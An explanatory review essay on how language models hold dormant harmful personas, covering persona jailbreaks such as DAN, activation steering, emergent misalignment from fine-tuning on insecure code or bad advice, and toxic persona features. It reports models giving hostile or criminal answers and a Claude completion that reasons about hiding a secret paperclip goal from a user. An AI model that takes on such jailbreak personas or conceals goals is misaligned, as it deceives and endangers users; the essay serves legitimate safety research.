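# Dormant harmful personas in language models and the jailbreaks that bring them out

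## How a language model comes to play characters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these programs, and train them to answer as one helpful character and to refuse requests for serious harm. But the program learned from human writing that depicts many swindlers, bullies, fanatics and murderous robots, and a user can sometimes get the chatbot to answer as one of them. Researchers call any character that a model can imitate, including its traits and manner of speaking, a persona. A harmful persona is willing to hurt or deceive people, or to help with serious wrongdoing. It is dormant if the model learned it in training and rarely shows it in normal use, but certain inputs can still bring it out.

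### Predicting the next word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). Training runs the model on real documents and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Olmo 3, an open model whose makers released copies from each stage of its training, was trained on 6 trillion tokens (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). A model with only this kind of training is called a base model.

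Knowing something about a writer makes it easier to predict what they will write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave a model a short scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the scene described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the scene instead described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would fall faster, then added that Pat was wrong. The next line of a forum quarrel or a novel also depends on who is speaking and what that person wants.

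Andreas also built an example small enough to check completely, an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with a single, unlabelled author for each article, and trained a small network to predict the text. Most of the articles that the network then wrote were consistent with a single A-type or B-type author. 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type, and the remaining 36% fitted only an O-type. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions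 89% of the time.

This is a toy example, and Andreas says that real models infer their authors less cleanly. Andreas also describes an older result on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that a single number inside it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, well enough to predict good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. Holding that number high or low set the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

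### From base model to Assistant

A base model has no particular tendency to be helpful. It continues whatever text it gets, and it is as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer. Developers can turn it into a chatbot by laying the text out as a script. The user's words become one character's line, followed by a cue for a character named "Assistant", and the model fills in what comes next. Shanahan and colleagues also add a hidden preamble that describes the Assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then whatever someone fitting that description would say.

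Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their preamble held 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, which two of them had written without much planning. None of the conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which the researchers attributed to the "personality" that the preamble had given them. So at least some of the refusing came with the character. This helps people who are building an assistant, but it also makes the assistant harder to defend, because the refusals may disappear if the model stops playing that character.

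A preamble alone is a weak safeguard, so developers also use post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Developers then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same order. Its chat version used about 2.2 million supervised examples and 260,000 preference pairs, followed by a round of reinforcement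 learning. These quantities are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in earlier training. Refusal training happens within these stages, through examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. Post-training produces the Assistant, the character a chat model answers as by default.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety post-training adds. They put harmful requests from two test sets to the released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and another AI model judged whether each answer gave real help. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of post-training. On AILuminate, the rates at the same stages were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning,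 in which the model learns to copy good examples, and the later stages reversed some of it. Even though these were plain requests that didn't try to trick the model, it still gave some unsafe answers at every stage. Latif and colleagues also cite earlier findings that safety training can be shallow and that further training can remove it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judgements with known answers. One was whether a statement, sometimes a negated one, was true. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states could recover the truth almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. On another judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training on average made the answers worse, although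 the information could be read from the models' internal states. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the model turned what it represented into an answer. This is the pattern one would expect if harmful characters survive post-training, but the support is indirect because neither task involves harm. Laubrock also traced some of the change to early layers of the network, which makes it hard to dismiss post-training as superficial.

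### An author and its characters

Writers on AI safety used to sort powerful AI systems into agents, which pursue a goal, genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, a pseudonymous writer called janus argued in the essay "Simulators" in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, that language models like GPT belong in a separate category. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. On this view, goals and beliefs belong to the simulacra rather than to GPT itself.

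Shanahan and colleagues adopted this view and explained it with the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object for others to guess would pick one and stick to it. A chatbot instead gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it hadn't chosen one in advance (unless the system wrote one down in hidden notes, which is easy to arrange). Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's role works the same way. At each point in a conversation, many characters fit what has gone before, each with some probability, and every new line shifts the probabilities. The opening description of the Assistant is short and the conversation can be long, so a user can lead the model to play a quite different character,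 on purpose or by accident.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. Rejected lovers and computers that turn on their makers are both common characters in the training text. One informal theory, the Waluigi effect, holds that training a model to play a character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out.

The fullest current statement of the idea comes from three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make two claims:

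1. During pre-training, the stage of pure text prediction, a model learns to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems both real and imagined.
2. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and it is mainly this persona that users deal with.

If both hold, one can predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do, given its traits. Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish "the Assistant", a character, from "AI assistant", the whole deployed system, much as one would distinguish Hamlet from the theatre. On their account, each training example also counts as evidence about the character, so a model rewarded for giving bad medical advice becomes more like the sort of person who gives it, including the other traits such people tend to have. They don't claim the account is original, crediting Andreas, janus and Shanahan among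 others, and they are unsure how complete it is.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some of the newest evidence that the Assistant is one character among many. It trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human beings, including 100 in which a helpful adviser is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The retrained chatbot did the same in ordinary chats. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.3% for the original model, and in none in which the user stayed polite. In further experiments, the Assistant picked up odd habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, but this reversed when instructions had first made the chatbot unhelpful. This pattern might arise if the model stores the Assistant alongside similar characters, but a fixed list of rules would not produce it. The paper notes,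 however, that learning from purely human stories may not fit well with the persona selection model.

### Jailbreaks and the first persona prompts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. A persona jailbreak does this by asking the model to be someone other than the Assistant. Many other jailbreaks involve no character. Marks and colleagues discuss near-gibberish strings that researchers find by automated search and that make some models comply. They think these strings exploit bugs in the model rather than change which character it is playing.

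Persona jailbreaks are nearly as old as ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot in late November 2022, and Know Your Meme dates the first "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt to 15 December. A 22-year-old college student wrote it and posted it on Reddit, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The prompt gave ChatGPT an alter ego without its usual restrictions, and in that role it offered opinions on Hitler that it would normally have declined to give. Vice described the general method as role play, in which the user gives the chatbot a character who follows different rules from OpenAI's. Users got slurs, conspiracy theories and a lot of swearing from the chatbot, and they kept revising the prompt into 2023.

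The student told Business Insider that other users were already making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT. DAN, which became the most famous persona jailbreak, was supposed to be a neutral character who ignored the restrictions, some of which seemed to block harmless material too. This complicates the idea that such prompts bring out a dormant harmful persona, since a character with no rules and a character with bad intentions may be quite different things inside the model. The record from these months is mostly screenshots and users' accounts, as measured success rates came later.

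### Activations, directions and steering

Researchers study what happens inside a model when it changes character by looking at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A model has several dozen layers, and each layer produces a list for every token, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the final list to choose the next token. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers or overwrite them.

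A list of numbers is a point in space, and a trait often varies along one direction in that space. In an invented model whose lists hold two numbers instead of thousands, the average might be (4, 3) over many lines by cruel characters and (1, −1) over many lines by kind ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the cruelty direction, (0.6, 0.8). We can score a new state such as (2, 1) by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and adding the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The kind average scores −0.2 and the cruel average 4.8, so this state is slightly nearer to kind.

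Steering means changing the state on purpose. Adding twice the direction, (1.2, 1.6), changes the state to (3.2, 2.6), which has a score of 4.0. Subtracting the same amount instead lowers the score to zero. The model then continues from the altered state. If its text becomes crueller or kinder to match, the direction helps produce cruelty. If nothing changes, the direction was only correlated with cruelty in the examples. Andreas's 98% result came from reading the state, and the 89% result came from a simple form of steering.

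Unlike this method, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to pick a trait in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few components drawn from a very large set. These components, called features, often match ideas that people recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet and, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Another feature was active when the model read scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write such an email, but it wrote one when this feature was amplified strongly enough.

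### Three meanings of "dormant"

People who say that something harmful lies dormant in a chatbot may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that a model keeps its harmful knowledge after it is trained to refuse. A model trained on text about fraud, for example, can still write a scam email. One competent harmful answer is enough to prove this, however the user got it, and every successful jailbreak produces one. The scam-email experiment did too, since Anthropic stresses that the experiment added no abilities to the model. But a library contains the same knowledge without having a harmful persona, so the knowledge alone doesn't show that a model has one.

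A stronger claim is that a harmful character remains in the model as a representation that can become active and change its behaviour across many topics at once. A bad answer alone can't establish this. Researchers need to find a direction or feature that is associated with such characters in ordinary text, show that it becomes active when the chatbot misbehaves, and show by steering that adding it causes the behaviour and removing it stops the behaviour. Even then, as Anthropic says of a feature for flattery, its presence shows that the model could behave that way, not that it will. Failing to find such a feature is weak evidence that the character is absent, because the features found so far are a small part of what the model has learned.

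The strongest claim is that a hidden agent with its own aims lies behind the Assistant, an idea popularly pictured as the shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the model is a neutral engine that runs characters and has no aims of its own. Shanahan and colleagues firmly favor the neutral view. They argue that a jailbroken chatbot's threats show that the model can support nasty characters, and that it is a mistake to see them as coming from an entity with its own agenda. A model imitating robots from the fiction it was trained on would also rant about destroying humanity. Better evidence for a hidden agent would be the same aims appearing whichever character the model was playing, and pulling the text away from what that character would plausibly say.

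Marks and colleagues looked at what post-trained models write outside the chat format, where there is no Assistant to play. Mostly they found no sign of an agent. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a bare request for a poem about cats as a fragment of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. In one experiment, though, the researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one that it strongly disprefers, and let the model finish the user's sentence. The model made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time, while the base model stayed close to even across many versions of the test. Something like the Assistant's preferences had influenced text that was supposed to be the user's. This goes slightly beyond what a neutral engine should do, though the preference was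 for the harmless task, and Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much either way.

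## How harmful characters are learned from text and survive training

Researchers accidentally found the clearest evidence that harmful characters survive post-training. In early 2025, they reported that they had further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, to write insecure code, and that it had also begun to praise Nazi ideology and give criminal advice.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer consisting only of code with a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. More surprisingly, when it was asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such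 as what it would do as ruler of the world, an AI judge marked 20% of its answers as misaligned, which here means harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also ran three controls. They trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it, for example for teaching. In the third control, they trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. None produced similar misalignment. The second control is the most informative because only the requests differed, not the answers. Supplying insecure code on request is helpful, but giving it to an unsuspecting beginner is careless or malicious. They therefore suspect that the intent behind the examples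 matters, not just their content. The persona selection model predicts this, because under that theory a language model learns from each example what kind of character would give that answer.

The last control shows that losing refusals and becoming hostile are separate changes, and either can happen largely without the other. Models trained to stop refusing helped with harmful requests but didn't become hostile in general. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave vicious answers to innocent questions.

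Another version of the experiment used only numbers. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 14,927 of the results with the instruction removed. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often in the sequences. The fresh copy gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Fine-tuning on sequences generated without the evil instruction had almost no such effect. Number sequences can't teach a model what a murderous character says about dinner parties or marriage, so the content of its answers must have come from what it already knew.

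The effect also appears in a base model, so it is hard to blame on post-training, which might have caused it by teaching the model a sharp contrast between good and bad assistants. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same insecure code. The resulting model answered every question with code, so they had to pose their questions inside a small web program. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the post-trained version of the same model in the same setting. A base model trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are doubtful because some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment. One was a line of code that would make a web page pop up an invitation to join a cult, which is both a security hole and sinister.

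### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

These findings are about what the models wrote. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change in GPT-4o's activations, which they could access because they work at OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code could also make a model broadly misaligned. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice how to get money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit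 money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley's group. An answer had to show malicious intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical, and wishing for more power didn't count.

To look inside, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. They trained it on the GPT-4o base model as it processed pre-training documents, using activations from the middle layer. This was a good choice for the question at hand, because it means that the features are components of the model as it was before anyone made it into an assistant. The search then went in four steps:

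1. They ran the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to draw out misbehaviour. For each feature *i* they computed the change Δᵢ = (average activity after fine-tuning) − (average activity before). They averaged this over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by it and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 in turn, adding the feature's direction at 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
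3. They tried each of the 40 at fifteen strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, and used the strongest setting that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. The ten features that then produced the most misalignment made the final list.
4. They subtracted each of the ten from the misaligned models, to see whether the misalignment went away.

Fine-tuning changes many features as a side effect, and steering shows which of them can cause the behaviour. The limit on incoherence is needed because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction makes it produce nonsense, and a judge may mistake some of that nonsense for malice.

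All ten features raised misalignment when the researchers added them to the original model and could lower it when subtracted from the misaligned models. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, appears in the paper as #10 because it came tenth in the first ranking.

### The toxic persona

Several kinds of evidence support the name. In web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. In one passage, two wartime airmen laugh about shooting at mansions and watching the windows rattle. In a large public collection of chatbot conversations, it is most active on jailbreak prompts, the answers they obtained and passages that users had pointed out as offensive. The words its direction most strongly promotes include "killing", "executions" and "assault". When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature and offered it a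 single wish, it produced a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. They describe the resulting character as comically evil.

Wang and colleagues also checked which jailbreaks activate the feature. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had another AI model pick out the persona jailbreaks, which describe a rule-breaking character in detail. They scored each prompt by the feature's highest activity on it. Persona jailbreaks scored higher in 96% of pairings with an ordinary instruction and in 93% of pairings with another kind of jailbreak, such as a request that poses as historical research.

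So the same feature is involved when bad training data changes a model's character and when a user tries to change it with a prompt. This is the best evidence linking emergent misalignment to jailbreaks, but it is weaker than the other evidence about the feature. A prompt that describes a villain should activate a villain feature simply because the model is processing that description. To show that the feature produces the harmful answer, researchers would have to remove it during a jailbreak and see the jailbreak fail. Wang and colleagues report subtracting it only from models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned.

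The other nine features make it harder to speak of a single harmful persona. Several concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice and one for sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Others concern conflict in fan fiction, scathing reviews and the playing down of serious things. Steering with the toxic persona makes GPT-4o recommend more crimes but doesn't make it get more facts wrong, whereas steering with one of the satire features does. The models fine-tuned on insecure code talked more about control and violations of privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one feature. Fine-tuning seems to bring out a mixture of features, and some of what a judge marks as evil seems closer to sarcasm.

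### Why bad advice activates a villain

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to lower its loss, the average of −log P over the tokens of the example answers, where P is the probability the model gave to each token. Raising one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, lowers its −log P from 2.3 to 1.6. A model playing a careful assistant gives low probability to bad advice, so its loss on bad advice starts high.

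A model trained on bad advice about car engines could lower its loss by learning thousands of separate errors, or by becoming more like the sort of character who gives bad advice. Wang and colleagues tested the second way by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona, changing nothing else, and measuring the loss on each set of examples. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. A character that already exists in the model is therefore a shortcut, because strengthening it makes all the bad answers more probable at once. The model also takes on the rest of that character, including its opinions about humanity and its ideas for making money.

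Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the character was already there. In fine-tuning, the model copies whole answers, which might carry traces of whatever produced them, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers about health, law or cars, or to insecure code. The model also became misaligned. A single number per answer contains far too little information to describe a harmful character, and the researchers suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation already present in the model.

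Researchers also ran the experiments on versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training. This GPT-4o had learned to answer every request, and before fine-tuning on bad advice it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas such as recommending suicide to people with ordinary problems. The fine-tuning made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the normal GPT-4o. So refusal training hadn't created the harmful character, and it gave no protection against this kind of fine-tuning. It did help under reinforcement learning, where the o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal one. The researchers guess that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it copies someone else's.

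Before the training that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini's written reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", the jailbreak character of 2022. The training examples contained only questions and scores, so the name DAN presumably came from earlier training text in which people discussed the jailbreak. If so, later models learned the character from people's attempts to jailbreak an earlier one.

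The feature can also become more active without any visible change in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the test still found no misaligned answers at all. (The process is easy to reverse, since a few hundred good examples were enough to suppress most of the misbehaviour.)

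### The Assistant's own features

Training on bad advice weakens features associated with a helpful assistant as well as activating a villain. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, repeated the search with the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most after this training. Many of the important ones concern explanations, advice and answers to questions. The feature that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens each of the chatbot's turns, and the web pages that activate it read somewhat like ChatGPT. Adding it back to the misaligned models brought misaligned and incoherent answers each below 1% in every model.

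Adding the misaligned features to a healthy model makes it misaligned, and removing them from a misaligned model improves it. But removing many of the helpful features from a healthy model did little to make it malicious. OpenAI describes the misaligned features as drivers of misalignment and the helpful ones as protection against it. This bears on the puzzle about DAN, who was supposed to have no rules but no bad intentions either. Weakening the Assistant isn't enough to produce a villain. Something also has to push the model towards one, although a weakened Assistant may make that easier.

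### The same features in open models

Researchers have also reported persona features like GPT-4o's in open models, so the evidence doesn't come only from a company studying its own model with tools that outsiders can't inspect. Arditi and Chen reported such features in 2025 after training sparse autoencoders for two open models, Llama and Qwen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3).

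Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same subject, one with good advice and one with subtly harmful advice, and compared the copies with each other. Wang's group had compared each fine-tuned model with the original, so some of the differences could have come from training on the subject, such as medicine, rather than from the harmful advice. In Vetter's comparison, the models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject, while those trained on good advice never did so more than 0.42% of the time.

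Of the 200 features that differed most between the copies, most had no obvious connection to harm and tracked things like the layout of a conversation. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play were more active in the harmful copy, and features for refusal, empathy and the identity of the assistant were less active. The researchers read descriptions of the features, picked about 30 plausible candidates in each model, 126 in total, and steered the healthy models with each. About a fifth caused misalignment. Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four that caused misalignment in Llama, and one of those that did in Qwen, by a different method.

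Steering had the largest effect in Gemma 3, using a feature that is active on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character. Vetter and colleagues labelled it "Harmful Jailbreak Persona". Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned and just under 10% incoherent, whereas no fine-tuning in the study produced more than 35% misaligned answers. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. The Gemma 3 result shouldn't be generalized to all open models, since the best features reached only about 35% in Gemma 2, 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. In Llama and Qwen, fine-tuning on bad security advice produced more misaligned answers than steering did.

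To check that the misalignment didn't come from luck, given how many features and strengths were tried, or from damage that steering does in any direction, the researchers also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same 200 in each model. For each feature, they took the highest rate of misaligned answers it could produce while the model stayed coherent. The random features averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, while the chosen features averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%. The averages for the chosen features are low because most of them did nothing, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The paper gives no such figures for Gemma 3, the source of the 62%, though I would expect the same result there.

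Subtracting the features from misaligned models gave less consistent results. Removing the jailbreak persona from Gemma 3 cut misaligned answers from 35% to 5% in the copy trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on bad legal advice. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair the models across all subjects. Evidently, a feature can be enough to produce a harmful character without being the one that a particular training set brought out. Strengthening features that training had suppressed often worked as well as subtraction or better, in line with OpenAI's follow-up. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2% in the copy trained on bad medical advice.

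### Tracing the features to web pages

If these characters come from pre-training, the training data should contain documents that produced them. None of the three companies behind these models has published its training data, so Vetter and colleagues instead used one million web pages from an open collection released by the makers of Olmo 3. They ran the pages through each model, computed the average activity of 23 harmful features on every page, and examined the 1,000 pages with the highest average for each feature.

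Villains recurred in the pages that activated the features, often in descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. So did domination, in stories of coercion and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who described the harm they did as self-defence. The pages that activated the sarcasm features covered many topics and shared only a mocking or cynical tone. Many were blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morals. Few of the pages with adult content activated any given feature, but those that did activated it intensely. Much of this text isn't harmful, which complicates any attempt to remove the source of the problem. For example, a survivor's account of abuse has to describe how an abuser talks.

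The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the pages themselves. As a first check, they used the raw top 1,000 pages for each of a model's features. The feature became more active, as intended, in 21 of 23 cases.

That still didn't make the models misaligned. For a fairer test, the researchers selected the most suitable pages for three of the features. They had one AI model write a question that each page could answer, and another remove the web clutter while keeping the human author's wording and tone. The models mostly stayed harmless at gentle training settings and often became incoherent at stronger ones. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a Gemma 3 run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

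In the next version, GPT-4o-mini used each page only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer. After training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and incoherent ones less than 10% of the time. Pairs made from Gemma 3's pages also produced misaligned answers in Gemma 2 at about the same rate, so the effect doesn't depend on a quirk in the text that affects only one model.

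To test whether any synthetic pairs would have had this effect, Vetter and colleagues made another set from randomly chosen pages. Gemma 3 trained on that set gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time under the same settings. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, which leaves the content of the pages to explain the difference. Across the two Gemma models and two training speeds, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the villainous pages as with the random ones. I'd treat this as suggestive, because each condition rests on a few hundred answers to eight questions from one fine-tuned model, and only one of the four comparisons is statistically significant on its own. Also, only the villainous pages had passed an extra filter that scored them for harmful content, so the result may reflect harmful content in general as much as the persona features.

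The human-written text seems to have failed because it is so unlike what a post-trained model would write that training on it disrupts the model before the model can learn a character from it. Wang and colleagues had the same problem earlier with real vulnerable code and real wrong answers to maths problems. Those examples barely activated the toxic persona feature, and the misaligned answers that appeared came with a lot of gibberish. Once the researchers set a limit on incoherence, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. Harmless human text also made models incoherent, but less so after GPT-4o had reworded the answers, even though the changes were hard to spot.

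Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may only attach a persona the model already has to the role of the Assistant, rather than give the model a new one. An essay about a tyrant is about somebody else, even if it appears where the Assistant's answer should be, while a cruel reply to a question in a chatbot's usual style is evidence about the Assistant. On this interpretation, which fits the results, the synthetic pairs link a character to the Assistant and the raw pages don't. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reply format from that of the machine-written phrasing. That would require training on cruel replies written by people, which these researchers haven't done.

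The larger gap in the evidence is that a page can activate a feature even if pages like it didn't create the feature. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these particular pages were in the training data, although large web collections are probably all similar. The direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pre-training and see whether the feature still forms, but Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to run it. Other researchers have begun to alter pre-training data, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that post-training then removed most of the effect on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

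### Did the characters exist before post-training?

Some of these features may instead come from post-training. Developers teach models to refuse jailbreaks by showing them jailbreaks, and a model might learn to recognise an evil persona while learning to refuse it. The four open models had all been through post-training before Vetter and colleagues started, so their work shows that the harmful features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that they date from pre-training.

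Wang's autoencoder, trained on the base model, is better evidence on this point, and two studies from 2026 add to it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* identified directions for various personality traits in copies of models saved at successive points in pre-training. Even directions from early in pre-training steered the finished chat model when added to it. Post-training mostly reduced how strongly the traits showed, and most of that reduction happened during direct preference optimization. Latif and colleagues, by contrast, found that Olmo 3's refusals came mainly from supervised fine-tuning. The two studies measured different things, but it's possible that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse and direct preference optimization weakens its unpleasant traits.

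Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only its pre-training. This made 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, across a broad range of questions. The result suggests that the direction came from pre-training, since one created by later training should have had no effect on the second model. The effect was small, much smaller than that of steering in the Gemma models, so the direction may have lost much of its strength in the transfer. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses the direction depends on the fine-tuning method, which is a reason not to treat the harmful persona as the inevitable result of bad data.

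Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on the post-trained version too, so most of the features must keep their meaning. Even the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, exists in base models. But Marks and colleagues also caution that features a model learned from human text may be easier for humans to recognise than ones it learned later. If so, interpretability researchers will keep finding characters from the web and will miss anything post-training has added that doesn't resemble human writing.

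### Paperclips

Some characters in the training text are machines. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, stopping just before it named a secret goal. The model filled in making paperclips as the goal, reasoned about how to hide this from the user, and then gave an ordinary answer.

An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this particular goal. The likelier explanation is that the model was writing an AI character with a secret goal and gave it the most familiar one. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

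This completion is almost no evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers wrote the part that said there was one, and a person asked to finish the same sentence might well have made the same joke. But it is decent evidence that the model can still play the scheming machine of fiction after post-training, and that a few words are enough to bring out that character.

### Which kinds of dormancy this supports

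Any successful jailbreak shows that harmful knowledge survives post-training. The new evidence supports the stronger claim that harmful characters remain as representations that can change a model's behaviour across many topics. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature passes all the tests for this, from its activity on ordinary text to the effects of steering. The results in the open models mostly agree, though they are uneven, as already described.

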